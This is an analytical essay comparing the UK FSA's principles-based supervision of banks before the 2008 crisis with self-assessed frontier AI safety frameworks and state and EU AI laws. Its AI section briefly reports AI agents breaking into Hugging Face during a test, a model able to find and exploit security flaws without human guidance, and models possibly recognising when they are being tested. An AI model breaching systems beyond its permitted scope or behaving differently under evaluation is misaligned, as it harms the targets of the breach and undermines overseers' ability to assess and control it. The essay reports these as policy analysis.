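*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Respondents had not asked to change it, though they wanted to know how to apply it. This is limited support, because firms have reasons to like a flexible regime, and Mills had helped to build the Consumer Duty. He did find that it becomes harder to establish who is accountable for a bad decision as AI systems act with less human involvement and firms rely on outside suppliers.

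Some of those suppliers are outside the FCA's reach. Mills found that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realise that the usual routes to compensation will not apply. Hughes reported in September that members of the House of Lords had challenged the FCA over whether to regulate such services (*FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026). In November the FCA set out its expectations for technology providers and social media platforms, as well as financial firms, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

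Mills also warned that many firms might depend on the same few models, so that one fault could spread quickly or many systems could make the same mistake at once. No firm could see this from its own records, and the FCA would miss it if it supervised firms one at a time. He therefore wanted the FCA to use its own AI tools to monitor shared models and patterns across firms.

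## Whether the principles caused the failure

The FSA preferred principles to detailed rules, and three large banks collapsed under its supervision. Many people concluded that the first fact explains the second. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The FSA regulated banks through principles.
2. Those principles let banks take excessive risks.
3. More detailed rules would have stopped them.
4. So principles-based regulation failed.

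### How far principles governed the banks

Capital and liquidity largely determine whether a bank survives, and the FSA's rules for both were exact, though they had serious faults. The 8% minimum for capital and the formula for risk weights came from international agreements, and large retail banks also had to meet the five-day liquidity ratio.

The Principles also had little influence on which banks the FSA watched. Julia Black explains that the FSA developed its risk-scoring system and its Principles at about the same time, but in separate parts of the organisation. Supervisors scored threats to the FSA's four legal objectives without reference to the Principles. They used the Principles only later, when the FSA was considering whether to punish a firm.

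The first premise is more accurate about the decisions that ruined the banks. No exact rule limited how fast HBOS could expand its property lending, how much of Northern Rock's funding could come from financial markets, or whether RBS could buy ABN AMRO. Simon Ashby, in *The Turner Review on the Global Banking Crisis*, a response to Turner from a British research forum, adds that the FSA proposed detailed Handbook text on how banks should manage risk, then scrapped it for banks and applied it only to insurers.

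Turner thought the FSA's reforms of insurance supervision had left insurers much better able to cope with the crisis. This is some of the best British evidence that more detailed requirements might have helped the banks, since the same regulator applied the same eleven Principles to both industries. But insurers generally depend much less on short-term borrowing, and the FSA had supervised them more strictly since the near-collapse of Equitable Life.

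### Whether the principles permitted the risks

A broad principle can forbid more than an exact rule. Suppose a bank has capital of 9% of its risk-weighted assets but borrows half its money overnight. It meets the 8% minimum, but a supervisor could still argue that it lacks the "adequate financial resources" that Principle 4 required. In the payment protection case, the High Court accepted that the Principles could require more than the detailed rules. The FSA therefore had legal grounds to object to a dangerous bank that met every numerical limit.

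The supervisor would have found it harder to win the argument with the bank, because it could point only to the word "adequate". This is a weakness of principles, but it does not explain why supervisors decided against capping RBS's commercial lending in 2005. They regarded growth targets as a matter for the bank. If they had held the same belief under a longer rulebook, they would probably still have left growth alone, unless a rule limited it.

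Someone who accepts the second premise could reply that the FSA adopted the wording and the trust together. It said its principles would give managers more choice, and it promised lighter supervision to well-run firms. By Black's own account, principles-based regulation in practice tends to shift responsibility to firms and rely on their internal controls. If "principles-based regulation" means all of this, the second premise is largely right. But it is then an objection to how much the FSA trusted banks, and a regulator could trust them less without rewriting its principles.

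### Turner's comparison of four countries

The third premise is about what would have happened under a different regime, so a natural way to test it is to look at countries that had one. The Financial Services Authority compared bank supervision in the United States, Spain, Canada and the UK for the Turner Review in March 2009.

| Country | Supervision | Result by March 2009 | Turner's tentative explanation |
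|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 30 staff from one agency on site at a bank of Citibank's scale, plus staff from two others | Severe crisis | |
| UK | 10 to 20 staff planned for each major bank, none permanently on site | Severe crisis | |
| Spain | Intensive and more rule-based | Less affected "so far" | Extra provisions in good years |
| Canada | Far fewer supervisors per bank, with less checking of individual files | Less affected | Mortgage rules and a leverage ratio |

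The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was the agency with more than 30 people on site. Turner concluded that American supervision had been no better than Britain's at preventing failures. He noted that the American failures included Washington Mutual and IndyMac, which, like Northern Rock, concentrated on ordinary banking rather than exotic trading.

The British figure in the comparison is a little misleading because it describes Turner's plan for the future. In October 2007 the equivalent of only four and a half people supervised RBS. The gap between the two countries before the crisis was therefore much wider than the table suggests, which makes the American failures even stronger evidence against the third premise. Turner also warned that staff numbers are hard to compare, since some regulators rely heavily on outside contractors.

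Spain's "dynamic provisioning" made banks set money aside in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. Suppose a bank has £100bn of loans and expects to lose an average of 1% a year over the economic cycle. In a good year it loses only £0.2bn, but it still deducts £1bn from its profits and puts the other £0.8bn in reserve. After five such years the reserve holds £4bn. If the bank then loses £3bn in a bad year, it can deduct the usual £1bn from its profits and take the other £2bn from the reserve.

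In Canada, a home buyer who put down less than 20% of the price had to have mortgage insurance. Turner estimated that subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers, made up only 2.5% of the Canadian mortgage market, compared with around 20% of new American mortgages at the peak in 2006. Canada also limited banks' total assets relative to their capital, which restrained their trading.

Both of Turner's explanations for Canada's success are rules, so that success is weak evidence for principles-based regulation. But these rules were strict, not especially detailed. A leverage limit can be stated in one sentence, whereas Basel II was hundreds of pages long and lowered many banks' capital requirements. At the end of 2007, RBS's tangible assets were 42 times its tier 1 capital. A limit of about 33 times, or a 3% leverage ratio, would have forced it to raise about a quarter more capital or shed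 about a fifth of those assets.

#### How much four countries can prove

Turner used the comparison to support his view that the FSA did not need many more supervisors than it already planned to hire. Four countries are too few to show that. Suppose close supervision cuts a country's chance of a banking crisis from 60% to 40%, which would be a large benefit. The chance of seeing what Turner saw, with one crisis among the two closely supervised countries and one among the other two, is then:

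(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) × (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 23%

If supervision makes no difference and every country has a 50% chance of a crisis, the same pattern has a probability of 25%. Turner's comparison therefore barely helps us distinguish between a large benefit and none. This calculation also treats crises in different countries as independent, although the same frozen markets affected all of them.

Spain's record soon got worse. Its property boom had collapsed, and the reserves from the good years were far too small to cover the losses on property loans, which overwhelmed many of its savings banks. In 2012 the government nationalised Bankia, which had been formed from seven savings banks, and borrowed about €41bn from its European partners to repair the banking system.

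If Spain counts as having had a crisis, both countries with intensive supervision had one, and only Canada avoided one. Using the same invented odds, this pattern has a probability of about 8% if close supervision helps and 12.5% if it makes no difference, which is still weak evidence. The comparison does show that detailed rules and many examiners don't reliably prevent bank failures, because the United States had both.

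Detailed rules can even lead banks to move a risk somewhere harder to see. Ashby describes how banks set up separate investment vehicles to hold packaged loans. If a bank holds £10bn of loans with a risk weight of 100%, it needs £800m of capital. If it moves them to a vehicle outside its balance sheet, it might need very little, even though it may have to take the loans back if the vehicle loses its funding. Ashby calls this "creative compliance" and thinks principles are one of the best defences against it, since a regulator can enforce their purpose. But the FSA had principles and still failed to deal with these vehicles.

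### Other explanations for the failures

#### Too little supervision

The FSA assigned too few people to RBS, and Northern Rock's supervisors held no scheduled meetings with the bank in 2005. The same problem appeared in the United States, whose regime had a reputation for detailed rules. In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Cristie Ford (2010) describes a programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own risk models. Seven staff oversaw five firms, and they completed no inspections in the eighteen months before Bear Stearns, one of the five, collapsed.

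These cases make it hard to defend thin staffing where banks do much of their own measuring, but more staff might not have been enough. Citigroup had dozens of examiners on site and still needed a government rescue in 2008.

#### The wrong capital and liquidity rules

Banks in many countries followed the Basel standards, which set no minimum for liquidity and let banks count weak forms of capital. These shared weaknesses explain why regulators with such different styles failed at the same time. RBS fits this explanation, since its core capital ratio was about 2% by the later standard.

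Ashby disagrees that higher capital requirements were the answer, arguing that capital is expensive, does little to prevent losses and can give managers a false sense of security. He quotes Howard Davies, the FSA's first chairman, who said in 2001 that "no amount of capital is enough" if a bank's managers are incompetent and its controls fatally flawed. That is true of a sufficiently reckless bank but is a weak argument against requiring more capital than RBS had. Extra capital also gives supervisors time to act after they discover that a bank's managers are incompetent.

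Ashby argues that the root causes were bad management, poor culture and badly designed incentives. The FSA had allowed Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS to use their own models after checking how they managed risk. This supports the view that the banks were worse run than they looked. It also makes it hard to accept Ashby's advice that the FSA should keep concentrating on banks' systems and controls, since the FSA had examined and approved those systems.

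#### A shared mistake about stability

For several years, events seemed to confirm the common belief that spreading risks had made banks safer. Long-term British government bonds paid more than 3% a year above inflation in 1990, but less than 2% by the mid-2000s. Investors looking for higher returns bought packaged loans, which made it easier to lend, and lending standards fell. House prices rose, and for a while the lower standards seemed to cause no losses.

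A large team of supervisors who shared this belief might have examined every loan and still thought the bank was safe. Turner therefore wanted regulators to invite outside academics to argue against the accepted view. Yet the International Monetary Fund, which praised the spreading of risk in 2006, had also warned in other reports that credit was growing unsustainably fast in several countries. Turner thought the major rich countries had often ignored the IMF.

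Banks could also have taken the same risks without believing they were safe. Ashby cites research by the economist Viral Acharya on why banks may prefer to succeed or fail together. If one bank fails alone, lenders may become wary of its rivals and charge them more. That makes surviving less profitable, so each bank has less reason to avoid the risks the others are taking.

#### Nobody in charge of risks across the system

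A bank's sensible emergency plan can fail if other banks have the same one. Five banks might each plan to raise cash in a crisis by selling £20bn of securities within a week. If buyers can normally absorb £30bn in that time, a supervisor who looks at any one bank may approve its plan. But if all five need cash at once, they will try to sell £100bn.

In Britain, no one was clearly responsible for spotting and addressing this sort of problem, a gap that Paul Tucker called "underlap". Turner found that the Bank of England had concentrated on using interest rates to control inflation, while the FSA, which could tighten the requirements for banks, mostly looked at banks one at a time.

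Turner considered three remedies. The Bank could write formally to the FSA about the risks and require a reply, the Bank could have the power to order the FSA to act, or the two could decide together in a joint committee. He saw advantages in the committee but thought none of the three would work unless the two staffs shared evidence and argued about it.

Underlap explains why British warnings led to so little action, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole crisis. Spain's central bank supervised the country's banks, so one institution could both study the property boom and tell banks what to do, yet the boom still ended in a rescue. Putting one body in charge may be necessary, but that body must also be willing to stop profitable lending, and politicians had pressed the FSA to regulate more lightly.

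Looking across the system could also backfire if supervisors push unusual banks to behave like the rest, because banks that all follow the same strategy are more likely to fail at the same time. Ashby warned that Turner's plan to identify "outliers" might create that pressure.

### Black and Ford on what the crisis discredited

Black called the crisis "a global experiment" in methods of regulation and concluded that "All of them failed at least once." On this view, we can learn little about principles-based regulation from the fact that it failed. But the experiment had no proper controls, and methods that all failed once may still fail at very different rates.

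Black also claims that the FSA may not have been "principles based enough". It supervised firms' treatment of customers closely, but never supervised banks' solvency as closely. Black thinks politics explains much of the difference. Ordinary customers are voters with a long history of being mis-sold products, while big banks could threaten to move their trading businesses abroad. If she is right, the FSA never tried close supervision of bank safety under broad principles, so we can't tell from the crisis whether it works.

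Black nevertheless wrote that the FSA's loss of trust in banks' managers had dealt principles-based regulation "a potentially fatal blow".

Ford, a Canadian law professor who works on securities regulation, denies that the crisis discredited principles at all. She gives three reasons. Many of the worst products were sold privately, outside the normal protections for investors. Gaps in regulation did more harm than how the requirements were drafted. The crisis was also global, and the rule-based United States fared no better than Britain.

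Ford does see a serious problem in letting firms work out the details of regulation. They usually have the best information, but they also have reasons to present it favourably. She thinks a regulator needs enough staff, direct access to information, the expertise to check it and the confidence to disbelieve what firms say. Without these, she writes, supervised self-regulation can slide into plain self-regulation.

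One difficulty with Ford's defence is that she includes an active regulator in her definition of principles-based regulation "as properly understood", so the failure of a regime that leaves firms alone cannot count against the idea. A government choosing a regime needs to know whether regulators who adopt principles tend to become passive. The FSA became passive towards banks but not in its work on fair treatment, and the American investment bank programme was also passive, in a country known for regulating by rules. In both failures, firms did their own measuring and few people checked it.

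### The case for fewer and simpler rules

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers, after banks rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Commission argued almost the opposite of the common argument, saying that regulators' attention to procedures and detailed rules had "all but guaranteed that the big risks would be missed". It wanted senior regulators to use their own judgement instead of ticking boxes, and warned that overly prescriptive international rulebooks could get in the way.

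It was right about the FSA's interest in process, and about how easily complicated capital rules can absorb a regulator's attention. But supervisors had identified some of the main dangers at HBOS and RBS years before the banks failed, and did not make either bank change course. More judgement would have helped only if supervisors had been willing to act on it, and the FSA's judgement of the ABN AMRO deal in 2007 was poor.

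Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued for simpler rules in a paper he presented in August 2012 with his colleague Vasileios Madouros. The Bank's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) summarises the paper. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of sight to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane thought regulators could likewise do better with simple rules of thumb.

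His reasoning depends on the difference between risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they don't. Adjusting the response to every detail makes sense under risk but may make things worse under uncertainty. Curry (2012), a climate scientist, quotes Haldane's explanation that simple rules are "more robust to ignorance" when the odds are unknown. A complicated model can match ten years of mortgage defaults almost perfectly by picking up accidents of those years, and then predict the eleventh badly. Investment Office's fuller copy of the Bank's summary calls such models "over-fitted" and adds that complex rules are very expensive to apply.

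Haldane's main example was the leverage ratio. In his data on large international banks, it was better than risk-weighted capital ratios at identifying the ones that later failed. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the leverage ratio "the single most important tool" for making banks safer. Ford, a leading defender of principles, also accepts that simple, exact rules may suit capital, because they limit complexity and save regulators' time.

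A leverage ratio used alone encourages banks to hold risky assets, and it may predict failure less well once regulators target it, because banks will change their behaviour. American deposit-taking banks had leverage limits before the crisis, and Washington Mutual still failed. These are good reasons to combine a simple limit with other requirements, as regulators later did, but they do not show that adding detail to the rules makes banks safer.

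### What the evidence counts against

There is strong evidence against letting a bank's own risk estimates determine its capital without a firm limit. Banks had reasons to underestimate their risks, and even honest estimates could miss a crisis unlike any in the banks' records. The evidence is also strong against leaving growth and funding entirely to boards, rewarding cooperative banks with less scrutiny, and supervising banks individually while nobody acts on the risks they create together. A regulator could do all of these things under a rulebook with no broad principles.

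It is much less certain whether broad wording made the FSA more deferential. It may have given supervisors less to point to when a bank resisted, but at RBS and HBOS they had seldom reached a real confrontation. It is also not settled how many examiners a large bank needs, although the FSA clearly had too few.

The most important untested approach is for a well-staffed, sceptical regulator to use broad principles to challenge a bank's strategy. The Prudential Regulation Authority now works somewhat like this, with much stricter capital and liquidity rules as a backstop. If its banks survive the next crisis, it will be hard to separate the effect of the supervisors' judgement from that of the extra capital.

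## How frontier AI safety frameworks divide responsibility

British banks could estimate their own risks, but supervisors wrote the capital formula and had to approve the banks' models. Developers of the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, decide much more for themselves. In a frontier AI safety framework, a developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them and describes the safeguards it will add if a model has them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with such a framework.

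Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three frontier AI safety frameworks. Anthropic's current version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's dates from 17 April 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026.

### Automated research under Anthropic's policy

All three companies worry about automated AI research. If models could do their developers' work, they might help produce more capable successors faster than anyone could test them.

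Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Suppose bigger computers and better methods normally multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by 9 each year. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9). If progress would otherwise have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, but AI tools brought it back up to 9, the tools would have doubled the pace (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would still not treat the threshold as crossed, because progress would be no faster than it used to be.

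Anthropic settled this point in its July 2026 revision. It argued that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is reasonable, but the company was deciding where to set a threshold that its own models were approaching.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risk, using outside testers where the company thinks it appropriate, and draft the Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. After colleagues have criticised the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going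 ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval, and they must have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. It covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", similar to how the FSA checked banks' systems but did not intervene in their strategies.

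The public may learn of a dangerous model only after Anthropic's staff have started using it. If the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. The company announced this itself, just before its shares began trading.

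### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines High and Critical capability levels for each. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released the model with stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's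 new monitoring at about 20%.

Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes apply an inconvenient threshold to itself. OpenAI gave the model its most alarming rating and accepted extra costs. But no outside body had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it assessed the model. It had a serious reason to do so, since its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July test.

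According to the website ConductAtlas, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before the company releases a model widely. The blog post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest revision but finds its governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

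### Promises the companies have changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic committed to pausing the development and deployment of more capable models if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The company made smaller changes before it dropped that commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, among other minor lapses. The new version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because Anthropic thought rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude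 Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risks the standard addressed. That may be right, but a bank would have needed its regulator's agreement to redefine capital eight days before a capital test.

By early 2026 the tests had become harder to interpret. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

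Two weeks later Anthropic published a complete rewrite without the unilateral commitment to pause. The new version contains plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

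The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In November 2026, Nobel and Turing prize winners were among those who signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

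In Anthropic's defence, the earlier policy always allowed for revision and included a warning that the company might retreat if competitors made no similar commitments. Coordination between companies is also a real problem. But a commitment to pause matters mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and it gives the public very little protection if the company can withdraw it as that point approaches.

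Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless. That may be the most likely case, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

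Anthropic can still slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. OpenAI has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). These decisions count against the view that competition makes any pause impossible, though a six-week delay is much easier to accept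 than stopping until a difficult safety problem has been solved.

OpenAI loosened its commitments in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new framework still requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a highly capable model, so the change was smaller than it sounds. More importantly, OpenAI may now "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI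 did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. According to the official digest on CalMatters' website, a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500m must write, implement and publish a framework. The framework has to cover certain subjects, including thresholds and safeguards, but the developer decides what they are.

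The developer must then follow what it has published, and California can fine it up to $1m for each violation. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law does not require the framework to be adequate, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework, and can weaken a strong one if it explains why.

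California's legislators chose this approach knowingly. A California State Assembly committee analysis says SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and contrasts it with SB 1047, a much broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, a principle like the FSA's requirement for "adequate risk management systems". A court could have judged a company's safeguards against that principle.

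The framework that California enforces may also be a different document from the one the public knows. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices matched SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework included practices that went beyond the law. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A company that broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy might therefore avoid a penalty for failing to follow its framework, although SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

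New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, to oversee these developers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the Act's clearest test of whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

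Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run. The auditor would find it harder to fail a company for promising too little, unless it had a standard other than the company's own framework.

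The European Union comes closest to requiring adequacy. Its AI Act sets a broad principle that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a developer still writes its own framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must justify its decisions to the European Commission's AI Office and normally bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market.

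The maximum fines also differ greatly. California's is $1m per violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a developer with $50bn in annual revenue. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5bn for the same company.

The US federal government has relied more on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that provides for government review of powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, the review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft that the industry resisted. In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

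### The FSA and AI oversight compared

A British bank needed the FSA's permission to operate, but an American AI developer needs no licence to train a frontier model, and none of the three state laws creates one that a regulator could withdraw. The federal government may have other ways to stop a model. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, mentions that the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 pulled earlier that year, but one blogger's remark is weak evidence that the government has a regular power to do this.

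AI developers also have no equivalent of bank capital. The American state laws do not require developers to hold anything in reserve in case their safety tests are wrong.

Outsiders currently get the best access to a developer by invitation. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. According to Vonk, they were to have a desk, a badge and a laptop at the company. The FSA's team for HSBC had no desk at the bank, but it had legal powers that Anthropic's evaluators lack. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

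AI developers are much more open with the public than banks were. The FSA sent its ARROW letters to banks in confidence, and outsiders learned how it had supervised Northern Rock only after the bank failed. Anyone can read Anthropic's thresholds and its list of changes to them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses ways in which its conclusions might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

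| Question | The FSA and large banks before the crisis | Frontier AI in December 2026 | AI oversight compared with the FSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The Basel Committee and the FSA set capital and liquidity rules and broad principles. Boards decided growth and funding. | Each developer sets its own thresholds. European law adds a broad duty to mitigate risk. | Thinner: no capital rule. More open: developers publish their frameworks. |
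| Who measures the risk? | Banks, using models that the FSA approved for capital | Developers, with some outside testers | Thinner: no American regulator approves the tests. More open: developers publish many results. |
| Who checks? | FSA supervisors | Company staff and reviewers the company chooses; the AI Office in Europe; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Thinner: no standing supervisor like the FSA's for each firm |
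| With what staff and access? | The equivalent of four and a half people for RBS in October 2007, with legal powers but no permanent place in the bank | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, by invitation; legal powers to demand information and test models in Europe | Closer access at one company, but without legal powers |
| Who can stop the activity? | The FSA, by restricting or withdrawing a bank's permission | The developer's leaders; the European Commission within its market | Thinner: no licence |
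| What follows a breach? | Fines, public censure and bans for individuals, if the FSA could prove its case | Fines of up to $1m per violation in California, or 3% of worldwide revenue in Europe; nothing automatic for breaking a voluntary promise | Thinner in the United States; larger potential fines in Europe |

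## What the FSA's record implies for self-assessed AI safety

The argument from British banks to AI developers has three steps:

1. Banks' assessments of their own risks failed at the FSA under conditions that we can identify.
2. The same conditions hold for frontier AI.
3. So developers' assessments of their own risks will probably fail too.

There were five such conditions. Banks gained by understating their risks. The FSA checked their procedures but left their strategies alone. It had too few skilled supervisors. Nearly everyone mistakenly believed that the financial system had become safer. Nobody acted on the risks that banks created together.

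One episode can't show how much each condition contributed, since all five were present at once. HSBC and Standard Chartered worked under the same regime and came through the crisis much better, so self-assessment doesn't ruin every firm. But the FSA couldn't tell in advance which banks had misjudged their risks. If a single AI developer could cause a catastrophe, a regime in which most developers judge their risks well would still be unsafe.

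### How far the conditions hold for AI

Private gain is the easiest condition to find. A bank that lowered its estimate of defaults needed less capital, and a developer that judges its model less dangerous can release it sooner and spend less on safeguards. Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition makes this incentive hard to resist, because a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would fund its next model. Thomas cites Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause and says that OpenAI cut its pre-release testing time.

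Developers don't always give in to competitive pressure. OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest risk rating for cyberattacks and paid for extra safeguards, and Anthropic delayed training a model by at least six weeks. These decisions are hard to reconcile with Thomas's claim that competition left Anthropic "no choice". One explanation may be that a dangerous capability is also a selling point. A model that can find unknown security flaws is obviously very capable, whereas a bank would not attract customers by announcing that its borrowers would default. Developers may therefore be more tempted to overstate how well their safeguards work than to understate what their models can do.

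There is also much less evidence of bias for AI. Economists detected bias in banks' estimates by comparing what several banks reported about the same borrower. AI developers mostly test their own models, so outsiders seldom have two estimates of the same danger to compare. But a developer's choices about testing can easily change the result. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks. The model completes 60% with good tools and ten attempts at each task, but only 40% with no tools and one attempt. The developer could report the 40% and avoid the stronger safeguards without falsifying anything.

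Checks on AI developers focus on procedure, much as the FSA's checks on banks did. In Anthropic's yearly review, outsiders assess whether the company followed its own policy, and California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. The comparison is weaker where outside testers examine the models themselves, which is more like reading a bank's loan files than reviewing its procedures. It is also weaker in Europe, where the European Commission can test a model and order it off the market, using powers that took effect only in August 2026.

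Governments are short of people who can judge this work. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law writes that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging developers' precautions (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, the knowledge gap between regulators and firms is wider in AI than in finance and is likely to grow.

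Outsiders also have limited access to frontier models. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that they could examine a model only if the company agreed, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The FSA's supervisors had legal powers to demand information and still missed a great deal. In the United States, at least, outside scrutiny seems to depend more on the company's cooperation for AI than it did for banks.

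The parallel between banking and AI is weakest on shared false confidence. Before 2007, bankers, regulators and the International Monetary Fund broadly agreed that banks had become more resilient. AI developers, by contrast, warn of catastrophe, and Thomas cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if this slows progress. A supervisor who objected to a dangerous model today would have far more allies than one who objected to mortgage lending in 2004.

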